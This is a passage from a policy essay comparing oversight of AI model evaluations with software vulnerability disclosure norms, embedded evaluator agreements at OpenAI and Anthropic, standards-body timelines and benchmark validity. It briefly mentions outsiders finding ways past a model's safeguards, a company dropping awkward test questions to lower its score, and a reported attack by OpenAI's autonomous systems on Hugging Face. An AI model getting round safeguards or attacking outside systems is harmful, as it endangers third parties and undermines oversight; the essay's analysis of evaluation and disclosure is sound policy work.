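Third-party evaluators are another candidate. By September 2026 key AI companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make the results useful. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what would make evaluators inside a company credible.

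The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control over what they publish. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluating organisation, give it other significant business, or make its payment depend on what it finds. Companies should bring in several organisations and let the evaluators say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff. Evaluators should also disclose what access they had. These requests are sensible because most of the reports examined in *Audit Cards* (2025) omitted the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access.

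An evaluator with those protections could publish what the company left out, so its role would be closer to the COMPare team's than to an editor's. It still could not stop the company from releasing the model or publishing an incomplete report. It would also depend on the company for access, whereas the COMPare team worked from journals and registries open to anyone.

Compulsory audits would not depend on the company's goodwill, but lawmakers are still learning about their pitfalls, according to Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. One pitfall is that somebody has to check the auditors, as Desai (2026) argues about a White House agreement on AI in *Schellman CEO*. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and could gain from stricter rules on who may audit. But medical journals show why auditors need checking. The *New England Journal*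 and *JAMA* remained listed as CONSORT endorsers while rejecting all 31 letters about trials that broke its rules.

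## Can outside pressure replace a regulator? The record of vulnerability disclosure

The COMPare team could only send letters of correction, which the journals were free to reject. Researchers who find security flaws in software can apply more pressure, because they can publish a flaw if the maker doesn't fix it, and customers then learn that the product is unsafe. Software companies have faced this threat since the 1990s, and for most of that time no regulator could make them fix anything.

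### The finder's choice

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a hospital's records software that would let a stranger read patients' files. If she tells only the software's maker, it may delay the repair, because repairs cost money and the hospital doesn't know to demand one. Meanwhile, a criminal could find the same flaw. If she tells everyone at once, the hospital can take the system offline, but criminals also learn about the flaw before a fix exists.

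The usual compromise is for the researcher to report the flaw privately and give the software's maker a date when she will publish it. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models a planner, acting for the public, who decides how long the flaw stays secret, and a maker who decides when to release a fix. Left alone, the maker typically takes longer than is best for society, because its customers suffer much of the harm from an attack. The planner can get the maker to release a fix sooner by shortening the secret period. In the model, extra time doesn't always produce a better fix.

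A real planner setting disclosure deadlines would need to know what repairs and attacks cost, but nobody had those figures when the first deadlines appeared. Researchers and software makers settled on the deadlines mostly by arguing.

### From mailing lists to a legal duty

In 1988 DARPA set up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University to handle security emergencies on the internet. It took private reports of software flaws and usually waited for the vendor to release a fix before telling the public. Some researchers and system administrators thought this let vendors delay fixes indefinitely. From 1993 they could post full details on Bugtraq, a public mailing list, which pressured vendors but also informed attackers.

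Two compromises appeared in 2000. A researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy published RFPolicy, which gave a maker five working days to reply to a report. If the maker did not reply, the finder was free to publish. A maker who replied and kept the finder informed could have longer to work on the fix. CERT/CC adopted a 45-day limit, after which it would normally publish a flaw whether or not a fix existed.

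In February 2002 two security researchers, Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal, submitted a draft on responsible disclosure to the IETF, which sets internet protocols. Participants objected that the IETF standardised protocols, not people's conduct, and the two withdrew the draft within weeks. The IETF's practice of testing proposals with running code would have been little help, because a program cannot show whether 30 days is a fair deadline for a software maker to fix a flaw.

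ISO and the IEC later standardised the procedure in two documents, but neither sets a deadline for repairs, so a company can follow both and still take a year to fix a flaw. ISO/IEC 30111, first published in 2013, describes how a maker confirms a reported flaw, then develops and releases a fix. ISO/IEC 29147, from 2014, covers the maker's dealings with outsiders, including how to receive reports and publish advice for users.

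The best-known disclosure deadline came from a company. In 2014, Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software. Google's researchers had previously let software makers choose the publication date for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019). Project Zero gave makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it.

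Project Zero has adjusted the rule several times since. In 2015 it added a grace period of up to 14 days for makers who had a fix nearly ready. In 2020 it tried keeping details secret for the full 90 days even if the maker finished early, partly to encourage more thorough fixes, as ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* reported. In 2021 it began withholding details for a time after a fix was released so that users could install it, according to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*. If a maker releases a fix on day 60, the details are now published on day 90. If the maker uses the grace period, they are published by day 120 at the latest. If no fix is coming, they are published on day 90. When attackers are already using a flaw, the Google Project Zero policy gives the maker only seven days.

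A small team could make these changes quickly because it didn't need a committee's approval. The makers had no vote, and some compete with Google. Project Zero says it handles flaws in Google's own products by the same process an outside researcher would follow.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the attack, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. Most of the Act's other duties, including having a policy for handling reports from outsiders, apply from December 2027.

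| Norm | Who set it | What the maker must do | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFPolicy, 2000 | One researcher | Reply within five working days | The finder may publish |
| CERT/CC, 2000 | A university centre | Release a fix within 45 days | CERT/CC normally publishes anyway |
| ISO/IEC 30111 and 29147, 2013–14 | International committees | Follow a procedure, with no fixed deadline | Nothing, unless a law or contract cites them |
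| Project Zero, 2014 | A team at Google | Release a fix within 90 days, or 104 with the grace period | Project Zero publishes |
| Cyber Resilience Act, from 2026 | EU legislators | Warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw | The maker has broken the law |

This is close to the staged route, though about 25 years passed between RFPolicy and a legal duty. The law also didn't adopt the researchers' main tool, a deadline after which the finder tells the public. The urgent reports it requires go to the authorities.

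### Shared code and unpaid maintainers

A 90-day deadline assumes that one maker controls the product. The Linux operating system reaches users through many distributors, such as Red Hat, Debian and Ubuntu, which ship much of the same code. If Debian releases a fix first, attackers can study it and go after Red Hat's customers. The distributors therefore share a private mailing list where they can prepare fixes together, but a flaw reported there may stay secret for at most 14 days.

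Project Zero normally refuses to share vulnerability reports with anyone but the maker. Its reasons include a greater risk of leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent decisions about who gets included. Open-source projects also fix flaws in public. Anyone can read the changed code and work out what was wrong, so Project Zero considers a public fix roughly equivalent to publishing the flaw.

Some maintainers have stopped keeping unfixed security flaws secret. In June 2025, Nick Wellnhofer announced that he would no longer observe embargoes for libxml2, a library for reading structured data that Apple, Google and Microsoft have all used. He maintained it as a volunteer and was spending hours every week on other people's security reports. He would now treat a security flaw like any other bug, visible to everyone and fixed when he had time.

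The threat to publish gave the finder no leverage over the volunteer who maintained the library. A company hurries because bad publicity could drive away customers, but a volunteer has no customers to lose and can simply quit. The companies that used his library could have paid for repairs, but the finder gave the deadline to him rather than to them.

### Did deadlines make companies faster?

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, and found that a software maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment once the flaw became public. For example, a maker with a 1% chance of finishing a fix on any day while the flaw is secret has about a 26% chance of finishing within 30 days. If publication raises the daily chance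 to 2.5%, the 30-day chance rises to about 53%.

Makers also responded faster to severe flaws and more slowly to flaws published by someone other than CERT/CC. The effect of pressure therefore seems to depend partly on who applies it.

Flaws were not published at random, so Arora and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of publication from the effect of the kind of flaw published. Some flaws become public because attackers are already using them, and makers would hurry to fix those anyway. Others become public because the maker has ignored them for months, which would make publication look less effective than it is.

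Project Zero's record looks even better at first. By July 2025, makers had fixed 95.5% of the 2,131 flaws under its 90-day policy within the deadline. One maker responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled how often it released security updates. According to figures the team published in 2022, the average repair took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier.

The grace period accounts for much of the high success rate. Since it began in February 2015, 60 of 1,927 flaws (3%) have gone public without a fix, compared with 35 of the 204 earlier flaws (17%). But 238 of the later fixes arrived during the extra 14 days. Makers therefore missed the original 90-day deadline for 298 of the later flaws (15%), which is hardly better than before. Some makers might have finished sooner without the extra days.

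Project Zero also chooses what to examine, and it concentrates on widely used products whose makers mostly have security staff. Its reports carry Google's name. The team acknowledges that some makers have moved its reports ahead of those that came without a deadline, so the flaws it reports may get fixed faster partly because other researchers' findings wait longer. If a maker with ten engineers fixes a flaw reported by Project Zero in 50 days but leaves a more dangerous one until day 200 to do so, its customers may be no safer. Project Zero would like more researchers to set deadlines so that makers have to weigh the flaws against each other, but the makers would still have the same number of engineers to fix them.

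Project Zero makes a stronger case for enforcing its deadlines. The team has extended a deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases, including 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors. Makers know that asking for more time will seldom work. Project Zero argues that publishing the few unfixed flaws gives attackers little help, because a typical report describes only one part of what an attack would need. That reasoning applies less well to a simple flaw that anyone could use the same day.

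### When AI finds the flaws

These norms developed when finding a serious flaw could take a skilled person weeks. AI can now produce reports far faster than maintainers can handle them, and some are worthless. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a data-transfer tool built into a huge range of devices, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws at the end of January 2026 after a flood of poor AI-written submissions.

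Accurate reports can be a problem too. If a maintainer can fix two flaws a week and receives 60 genuine reports on the same day, about 26 fixes will be ready after 90 days. A finder who keeps to the deadline would then publish the other 34 before they are fixed. A one-year deadline would give the maintainer enough time, but attackers can use AI as well, and Project Zero's main reason for urgency was that attackers often find the same flaws as researchers. AI therefore strengthens the argument for a shorter deadline but also makes one harder to meet.

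Google's most recent change kept the 90-day deadline. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero, within about a week of reporting a flaw, publicly names the affected product and the date the deadline expires. It withholds the technical details. The trial also covers Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind that uses AI to find flaws. Companies that build on the affected code get early warning that they will need a fix. The notice doesn't give overworked maintainers more time, so finders who use AI may also have to limit how many reports they send at once, or send a tested fix with each one.

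### What counts as a flaw in an AI model?

In 2025 Longpre and colleagues proposed applying the norms of software disclosure to general-purpose AI. People who find flaws would report them on a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, and would promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. A shared system, similar to CERT/CC's for software, would pass each report to everyone it affects, since a trick that gets past one company's safeguards may also work against its rivals'.

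The legal protection matters because researchers usually reach an AI model through an account that the company can close, whereas a researcher testing ordinary software on her own computer can keep working even if its maker objects. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a Stanford HAI policy brief based on a study of seven leading developers, says AI companies often block safety research through their terms of service or suspend researchers who report flaws.

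A deadline suits some discoveries better than others. In the example of the company with the 100 virus questions, an outsider might find a way to make the model answer questions that its safeguards should block. This is much like a software flaw, because the company can probably strengthen the safeguards, and publishing the method before it does would help people with bad intentions. A few weeks of secrecy therefore makes sense. But if the company had released the model for download, it could not repair the copies that people already had, and no deadline would make publication safe.

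Suppose the outsider finds that the model does far better in laboratory trials than the company's test suggested. The company might need to retrain the model or restrict who can use it, which could take months. The outsider could still publish the overall result without the laboratory details, much as Project Zero announces that a flaw exists without describing it.

An outsider might also find that the company got its score below the 60% line by dropping 16 awkward questions. Secrecy here protects only the company, because an attacker learns nothing useful from a misleading percentage. The company might still deserve a few days to correct factual errors in the outsider's account.

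### How companies have responded to evaluators

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for signs that AI companies act on what outsiders find. The four researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about advanced models. The researchers classed 211 as adverse, meaning they concerned an identifiable model or developer and described something that might pose a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 also met the study's criteria for significant risk.

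For 154 of the 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. They counted a response only if it was a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. They documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

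The 14% of findings that got a response can't be compared directly with the 96.9% of flaws fixed under Project Zero's deadline, because one figure counts responses and the other counts fixes. A software fix counts even if the maker never acknowledges the finder. But if an AI company retrained a model because of an evaluation and didn't say why, the Belfer Center study would record no response. Some findings may also have had no obvious remedy. The study therefore can't show that companies ignored 86% of the findings, only that the public can't tell whether they did.

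Companies can give a traceable response to outside recommendations when they want to. Before OpenAI released its downloadable gpt-oss models, it asked outside experts to review how it had estimated the worst that someone could do with them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company changed its method as a result, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others. But OpenAI chose to request the review and publish its responses, whereas Project Zero sends reports to software makers without being asked.

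### Can evaluators publish without permission?

Project Zero can put pressure on software makers because it can study their products without their consent and publish its findings when the deadline passes. Evaluators who test unreleased models can do neither, because they work on the developer's terms.

OpenAI's conditions for outside testers used to be strict. The contract excerpts it published in November 2025 required testers to get its written approval before publishing research based on their assessments. The contract's terms and any results from unreleased models were confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it approved reports by METR, Apollo Research and others. But a tester with an unwelcome result could not set a deadline and publish without approval once it passed.

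In September 2026 OpenAI issued new principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that developers would get time to fix findings before publication and could request redactions. Assessors would, among other things, examine OpenAI's safety cases (structured arguments that the company is adequately managing the risks of a given activity) and test whether its safeguards withstand attempts to get round them.

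Software disclosure deadlines also give vendors time to fix a problem, but RFPolicy, CERT/CC and Project Zero all added a date after which the finder could publish regardless. If an AI developer decides how long it needs, the arrangement is closer to the one Google's researchers gave up because fixes took over six months. A developer also has more reason to delay bad news when it is about to launch a model.

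On 16 November, OpenAI announced the first agreements under the new approach, pilots with four organisations, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Three days earlier, the non-profit laboratory Transluce had published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the report first and can request the removal of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the company's management will read it.

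Apollo Research, which will spend four months inside OpenAI, negotiated a limit on redactions. Under the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of Apollo's work as an essential part of the deal.

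METR has more freedom at Anthropic. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR's team would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto the conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). But it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

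| Who publishes | What the company can hold back | What the outsider can still make public |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, on a software flaw | Nothing after the deadline | The full technical report |
| Testers under OpenAI's 2025 contract terms | Any research from the assessment that it has not approved | What OpenAI approves |
| Transluce at OpenAI, 2026 | Non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Its conclusions on released models, the access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |
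| Apollo Research at OpenAI, 2026 | Confidential evidence; employees' unconfirmed statements | Its conclusions, and how redactions or refusals limit them |
| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Certain sensitive findings | Its risk assessments, without a veto on the conclusions |

Some redactions are reasonable because, as Anthropic points out, information about its safety work could help malicious people or reveal commercial secrets. Project Zero also withholds details, but only until a set date, while a redaction may be permanent. The right to say that something is missing partly makes up for this. If Transluce reported that OpenAI had refused it the data it needed to check a safety claim, readers could draw their own conclusions.

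Outside pressure helped bring about these agreements. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". His promise came after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and after Anthropic had promised a similar programme. The pilots offer less access than Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

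A company that made a promise under pressure can therefore still decide what the promise means, though publication can bring consequences for the company. NPR reports that an evaluator's account of how far Anthropic had used AI to speed up its own model development led to concern in the field, and that some people called for new regulation. The outside report increased the demand for a regulator.

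The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concludes that formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. Legislators could borrow the deadline used in vulnerability disclosure without choosing a test. For example, they could require a developer to answer every serious finding in writing within 90 days, then let the evaluator publish the finding and the answer without any details that would help an attacker. The company with the virus questions could still reject an evaluator's criticism, but it would have to give its reasons in public, and an auditor could check whether it had made the changes it promised.

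## Speed: how long each route takes

Legislators could fairly quickly introduce a 90-day deadline for answering evaluators, because nobody would have to agree on a test first. Drafting a standard for the test itself and getting most of its intended users to adopt it takes longer.

TLS 1.3, the protocol that encrypts traffic between browsers and websites, took a long time to draft but was adopted quickly. The first draft appeared at the IETF in April 2014, and the IETF published the standard in August 2018. *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018* (Huitema, 2021) reports that by January 2021 the major browsers supported TLS 1.3 and it protected a large share of connections. The CONSORT checklist took about two years to draft, but 19 years after it appeared, the COMPare team still found breaches in most of the trials it checked.

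| Standard | Route | First proposal | Text | Drafting time | Use afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.3 | Bottom-up | April 2014 | August 2018 | 4 years 4 months | In major browsers by 2021 |
| CONSORT | Mostly bottom-up | 1994 | 1996 | About 2 years | Breaches in 58 of 67 trials from late 2015 |
| ISO/IEC procedures for software flaws | Staged | February 2002, in a draft to the IETF | 2013 and 2014 | 11 to 12 years | No figures; separate EU reporting duties began in September 2026 |
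| US rule on posting trial results | Staged | 2007, when Congress passed the law | 2017 | About 10 years | 40.9% of due trials on time by September 2019 |
| International network's evaluation guide | Staged, voluntary so far | December 2025 | July 2026 | 7 months | Not yet known |
| EN 18286 | Top-down | May 2023 | Cited in October 2026 | 3 years 5 months | High-risk duties start in December 2027 |
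| EU Code of Practice | Top-down | September 2024 | July 2025 | 9 months | Duties began in August 2025; Meta refused to sign |
| White House testing framework | Top-down | June 2026 | August 2026, unpublished | At most 9 weeks | No start date announced |

The top-down cases took between nine weeks and almost three and a half years, so the route alone is a poor guide to drafting time. How many people have to agree, and on how much detail, seems to matter more. The Code of Practice, for example, leaves the test methods open.

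The table also makes the bottom-up route look faster than it is, because the count starts only when somebody proposes a text. Researchers had been publishing software flaws on Bugtraq for more than eight years before two of them sent a draft to the IETF. On the top-down route, people gain much of that practical experience after the text is written, if at all.

Large international standards bodies have usually been slow. The IEC, which shares its procedural rules with ISO, reported in 1991 that its standards took 87 months on average, or more than seven years. By 1999 it was finishing a fifth of them in under three years. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) cites both figures and adds that most standards bodies still took several years to develop a significant standard. These numbers are old, but EN 18286 suggests several years is still realistic.

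### Why a slow committee can beat a fast market

Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, used a mathematical model to compare two ways for companies to settle on a common standard. In a committee, they negotiate before anyone commits. In a market, each company can irreversibly commit to its own standard by launching a product built to it, hoping that the others follow. The committee was slower but more likely to produce a common standard, and it performed better overall even when the delay was taken into account.

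A simple model of a standards committee shows where the delay comes from. Suppose the company with the 100 virus questions and its closest rival each want their own test to become the standard. A company gets 5 if its own test wins, because it can keep its software and old scores, and 3 if the rival's wins. Without a standard, both get nothing. In each round of talks, the companies decide simultaneously whether to concede. If both concede, they toss a coin to choose the test, and each gets 4 on average. If neither concedes, they meet again, and the delay reduces the value of any agreement by 10%.

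A company that knew its rival was about to concede would hold out for the 5. One that knew its rival would never concede would give in at once and take the 3. If the companies are evenly matched, each concedes with a probability *p* that makes the two choices equally good for the other:

- Conceding is worth 4*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + *p*.
- Holding out is worth 5*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*)(3 + *p*). The last part is the value of starting again next round, after the 10% loss.

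Setting these equal gives 0.9*p*² − 2.2*p* + 0.3 = 0, so *p* is about 0.145. The talks continue only if both companies hold out, which has a probability of 0.855 × 0.855, or about 73%. Each round therefore has about a 27% chance of ending the talks, so agreement takes 1 / 0.269, or about 3.7, rounds on average.

If the winner's prize rises from 5 to 8, the coin toss is worth 5.5, conceding is worth 3 + 2.5*p*, and holding out is worth 8*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*)(3 + 2.5*p*). The equation becomes 2.25*p*² − 5.05*p* + 0.3 = 0, and *p* falls to about 0.061. Each round then has a 12% chance of ending the talks, so agreement takes about 8.4 rounds on average.

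The bigger prize raises what each company can expect from the talks only from 3.14 to 3.15, because the longer wait cancels nearly all of the increase. If they had tossed a coin at the start, each could have expected 4 before the change and 5.5 after it.

With the original numbers, the market is faster than the committee. In each round, either company can launch its own test. If only one launches, it gets 5, and the other follows and gets 3. If both launch at once, their tests are incompatible and both get nothing. If the rival launches with probability *q*, launching is worth 5(1 − *q*), and waiting is worth 3*q* + 0.9(1 − *q*) × 5(1 − *q*). The two options are worth the same when *q* is about 0.46. The market then settles in about 1.4 rounds on average, but 30% of the time it settles on two incompatible tests. Each company can expect only 2.69, less than it would get from the slower committee.

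Farrell and Saloner also examined a mixture in which companies negotiate but any of them can launch in the meantime. In their model, this mixture worked better than the committee alone. The more agreement matters compared with whose standard wins, the more the mixture behaves like an ordinary committee.

AI evaluation already resembles this mixture, since companies can comment on NIST's drafts while using their own tests. But two competing tests do less damage than two competing network protocols, because a company can run both tests on the same model if it pays for the extra work, whereas a double launch in the example leaves everyone with nothing.

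The coin toss looks attractive partly because the example treats the two tests as equally good. Farrell and Simcoe instead assume that each side privately knows the quality of its own proposal. The side with the better proposal has more to gain from winning, so it holds out longer, and the talks end with the better standard. How long each side will wait is proportional to the gap between the winner's and loser's shares, divided by the loser's share. If the loser's share is 3, raising the winner's share from 5 to 8 increases that ratio from 2/3 to 5/3, which makes the wait two and a half times as long.

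One suggestion is to let the talks run for a while and then have a neutral party choose, even one that can't tell which proposal is better. This can work better than endless talks or an immediate coin toss. A government deadline can have the same effect if the government is prepared to choose when time runs out. When JTC 21 missed its deadlines, the EU postponed the law instead of choosing.

### What happened when companies joined the IETF

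The IETF provided a real-world test of whether higher commercial stakes slow a committee down. The private sector's share of its participants rose from roughly half in 1993 to more than 80% by 2001. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) collected the 3,521 drafts that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003 and analysed the 2,601 that their authors revised at least once. More than a third of those expired without becoming an RFC.

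Proposed Standards took 774 days on average from the first draft to the last. The average rose unevenly from 490 days for those begun in 1993 to 1,002 for those begun in 2001. It was 488 days for those begun in 1998, and it fell to 703 for those begun in 2003.

Other factors, such as harder technical problems or overworked chairs, could also have caused the slowdown. To isolate the effect of commercial conflict, Simcoe compared standards with the IETF's other kind of RFC, which describes an idea or an experiment without endorsing it. Both kinds go through the same publication process, often in the same working group, but companies have less reason to fight over the second. An overworked chair should therefore delay both, while a fight over whose technology gets endorsed should delay mainly the standards.

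Simcoe measured commercial interest by the share of organisations on a group's mailing list that had company email addresses, and called this share the "suit-to-beard ratio". Each additional percentage point added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, compared with the unendorsed documents. A rise of 30 percentage points would add 234 days, or nearly eight months.

The estimated slowdown depends on the method. Simcoe (2008), an earlier draft, estimated 5 to 8 days. In the 2010 manuscript, comparing documents within the same working group gives 5.4 days, and correcting for drafts that switched between kinds gives 12.3 days. The journal article, Simcoe (2012), also links the slowdown to conflicts created by the internet's commercialisation.

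One weak point in Simcoe's method is the assumption that nobody fights over unendorsed documents. Huitema describes an informational RFC on routing that was part of a very contentious effort, in which consensus was hard to reach both in the working group and across the IETF. If such fights were common and grew with commercial interest, the method would understate the delay that companies caused.

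Standards with an academic or non-profit author were also slower, by three to six months in most of the comparisons. Simcoe suggests that these authors have less to trade. A large company can concede a point in one working group in return for support in another, but a professor who works on a single standard can't. Universities and non-profits do much of the work on AI evaluation, so they could face the same problem in a committee full of developers.

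Standards that took longer went on to receive more citations from other RFCs, patents and academic articles, but unendorsed documents that took longer did not. The long arguments may have produced better standards, or participants may have argued longer over the standards they knew would matter. The 2008 draft leans towards the second explanation, partly because people had sent more emails about the heavily cited documents before publication. Citations are also a poor measure of success. Huitema found only a loose connection between how often people cited an RFC and how widely they used it.

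Farrell and Simcoe's *Four Paths to Compatibility* (2011) discusses starting early, before companies have committed to rival designs, as one way to avoid deadlock. But companies have little incentive to contribute technology when they see no commercial opportunity, so early standards rely heavily on universities and government laboratories. Early choices can also be hard to undo.

### Where the time goes

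Huitema took 20 random RFCs from 2018 and traced each one from its first draft to publication. Those that went through the IETF's own process took an average of three years and four months. About 80% of that time passed before the last call to the whole IETF, mostly in the working group. The IETF-wide review took 10%, and editing and publication took the other 10%.

If other standards bodies are similar, reforms to the final stages won't save much time. For example, CEN and CENELEC's decision to let some drafts skip the formal vote doesn't shorten the arguments before a draft is ready.

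Huitema also sampled 20 RFCs each from 1998 and 2008. The median time was 365 days in 1998, 1,081 in 2008 and 1,221 in 2018, so most of the slowdown had happened by 2008. The IETF also had fewer people to review each document. Its meetings drew about eight participants per RFC published in 1998 and about five in 2018. The medians are rough because each comes from only 20 documents, and they leave out abandoned drafts.

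The IETF's records don't show how much of the working groups' time went on arguments, but some of it clearly went on useful work. During the four years of work on TLS 1.3, participants built and tested several versions, researchers checked the design mathematically, and trials on real networks revealed problems when the text was almost finished. In another group, everyone agreed an update was necessary, but few people were interested enough to read the drafts. By contrast, an eight-page addition to an existing web protocol took about 11 months, and Firefox and Chrome both adopted it.

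One document in the sample, RFC 8456, is close to an AI evaluation protocol. It describes how to measure the performance of the software that controls a network. It took about three and a half years, from March 2015 to October 2018, even though it is only informational. One of its authors said that was typical for the group that writes such tests. Makers of testing products have since implemented its methods.

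### How many model releases can a standard wait for?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 five months later, in November, according to its announcements. The White House framework took less than half that time, the Code of Practice took almost twice that time, and EN 18286 and RFC 8456 each took about eight times as long. Five months is only one company's interval, and a new model doesn't always need a new test. Still, a committee that starts work on a specific test today could easily publish it after the models it was designed for have gone out of use.

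Whether a long wait for a standard matters depends on how quickly its text goes out of date and on what happens in the meantime. Reporting standards do best on both counts. A reader needs to know the number of questions and the exact model version whether the model is from 2026 or 2029. CONSORT went 15 years between its last two revisions. A developer can also follow STREAM without waiting for rival developers to do the same, and readers of its reports benefit immediately.

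Some parts of a test protocol can also wait for a slow committee. Eight releases from now, evaluators will still need to check for leaked questions and calculate a margin of error. The questions may last only one or two releases. Once every new model gets 98 of the 100 virus questions right, the test can't show which model is more dangerous. The committee could write the general method, but somebody else would have to replace the questions between its meetings.

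Access rules go out of date slowly, because 20 working days with a model means much the same from one release to the next. But if agreement on the rules took three years, evaluators without adequate access would miss about seven releases at Anthropic's pace. They could test those models later, when people were already using them.

The pass mark is the hardest to delay. Until there is a common one, each company launches under its own, and a common one could stop a launch worth a great deal of money. The committee example suggests that such high stakes would make the talks long, but they may last even longer than it suggests, because it assumes that both sides lose by waiting. Suppose the company earned 0.4 in every round without a common pass mark, because it could keep selling models that a stricter one would block. With the same 10% discount, holding out forever would be worth 0.4 / 0.1,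 or 4, which is more than the 3 it would get by accepting its rival's pass mark, so it would never concede.

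## Quality: does the resulting test measure the right thing?

A standard that is ready before the next model release is of little use if its test is unrelated to danger. Evaluators need a test to be reliable, meaning it gives similar scores when repeated under the same conditions. They also need it to be valid, meaning it measures what it is supposed to measure, and even a very reliable test can be invalid.

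### A precise score for the wrong thing

Suppose the company's next model answers 80 of the 100 virus questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, calculated as before, runs from about 72% to 88%.

NIST's *New Report*, an introduction to its guide AI 800-3, distinguishes two possible meanings of this score. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on these 100 questions, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. If the model gives the same answers every time, its benchmark accuracy is 80% with no margin of error. The range from 72% to 88% applies to generalised accuracy, and only if the 100 questions resemble a random draw from that population.

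With 10,000 questions, the range would shrink to between 79.2% and 80.8%. The company would then know almost exactly how well its model answers troubleshooting questions, but it would be no closer to knowing whether a novice could use the model to grow a virus. The margin covers only chance in the choice of questions, and 9,900 more questions of the same kind would leave out whatever the first 100 left out. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, also notes that a benchmark can reproduce its score perfectly while covering too little of what it is meant to measure.

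*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides validity into several parts, taken from psychological testing. A test has content validity if its questions cover all the important parts of the ability, convergent validity if its scores agree with those of other tests of the same ability, and predictive validity if its scores predict later performance. The company mostly needs predictive validity, because it wants to know what will happen in somebody's laboratory.

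The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests how a benchmark can fall short. They chose models that did well on relevant biology benchmarks and used them without safety classifiers, yet about as many novices finished the core steps with AI as without it, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A possible reason, based on the chat logs, is that the models often supplied wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task. They did give usable instructions for growing cells, a task that 68.8% of the AI group completed, against 55.3% of the others.

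Even in computer-based tests, whether language models appear to help novices depends on the benchmark. In Zhang's study, access to the models raised novices' overall accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On a long-form virology test, however, novices scored 53% with the models and 58% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

Both studies compare novices who had models with novices who had none, so neither directly measures predictive validity. That would require comparing novices whose models had different benchmark scores.

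### What audits of existing benchmarks found

Researchers write most AI benchmarks, and other people adopt the ones they find useful. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search and a language model reduced these to 522, from which 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

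About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested, including that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

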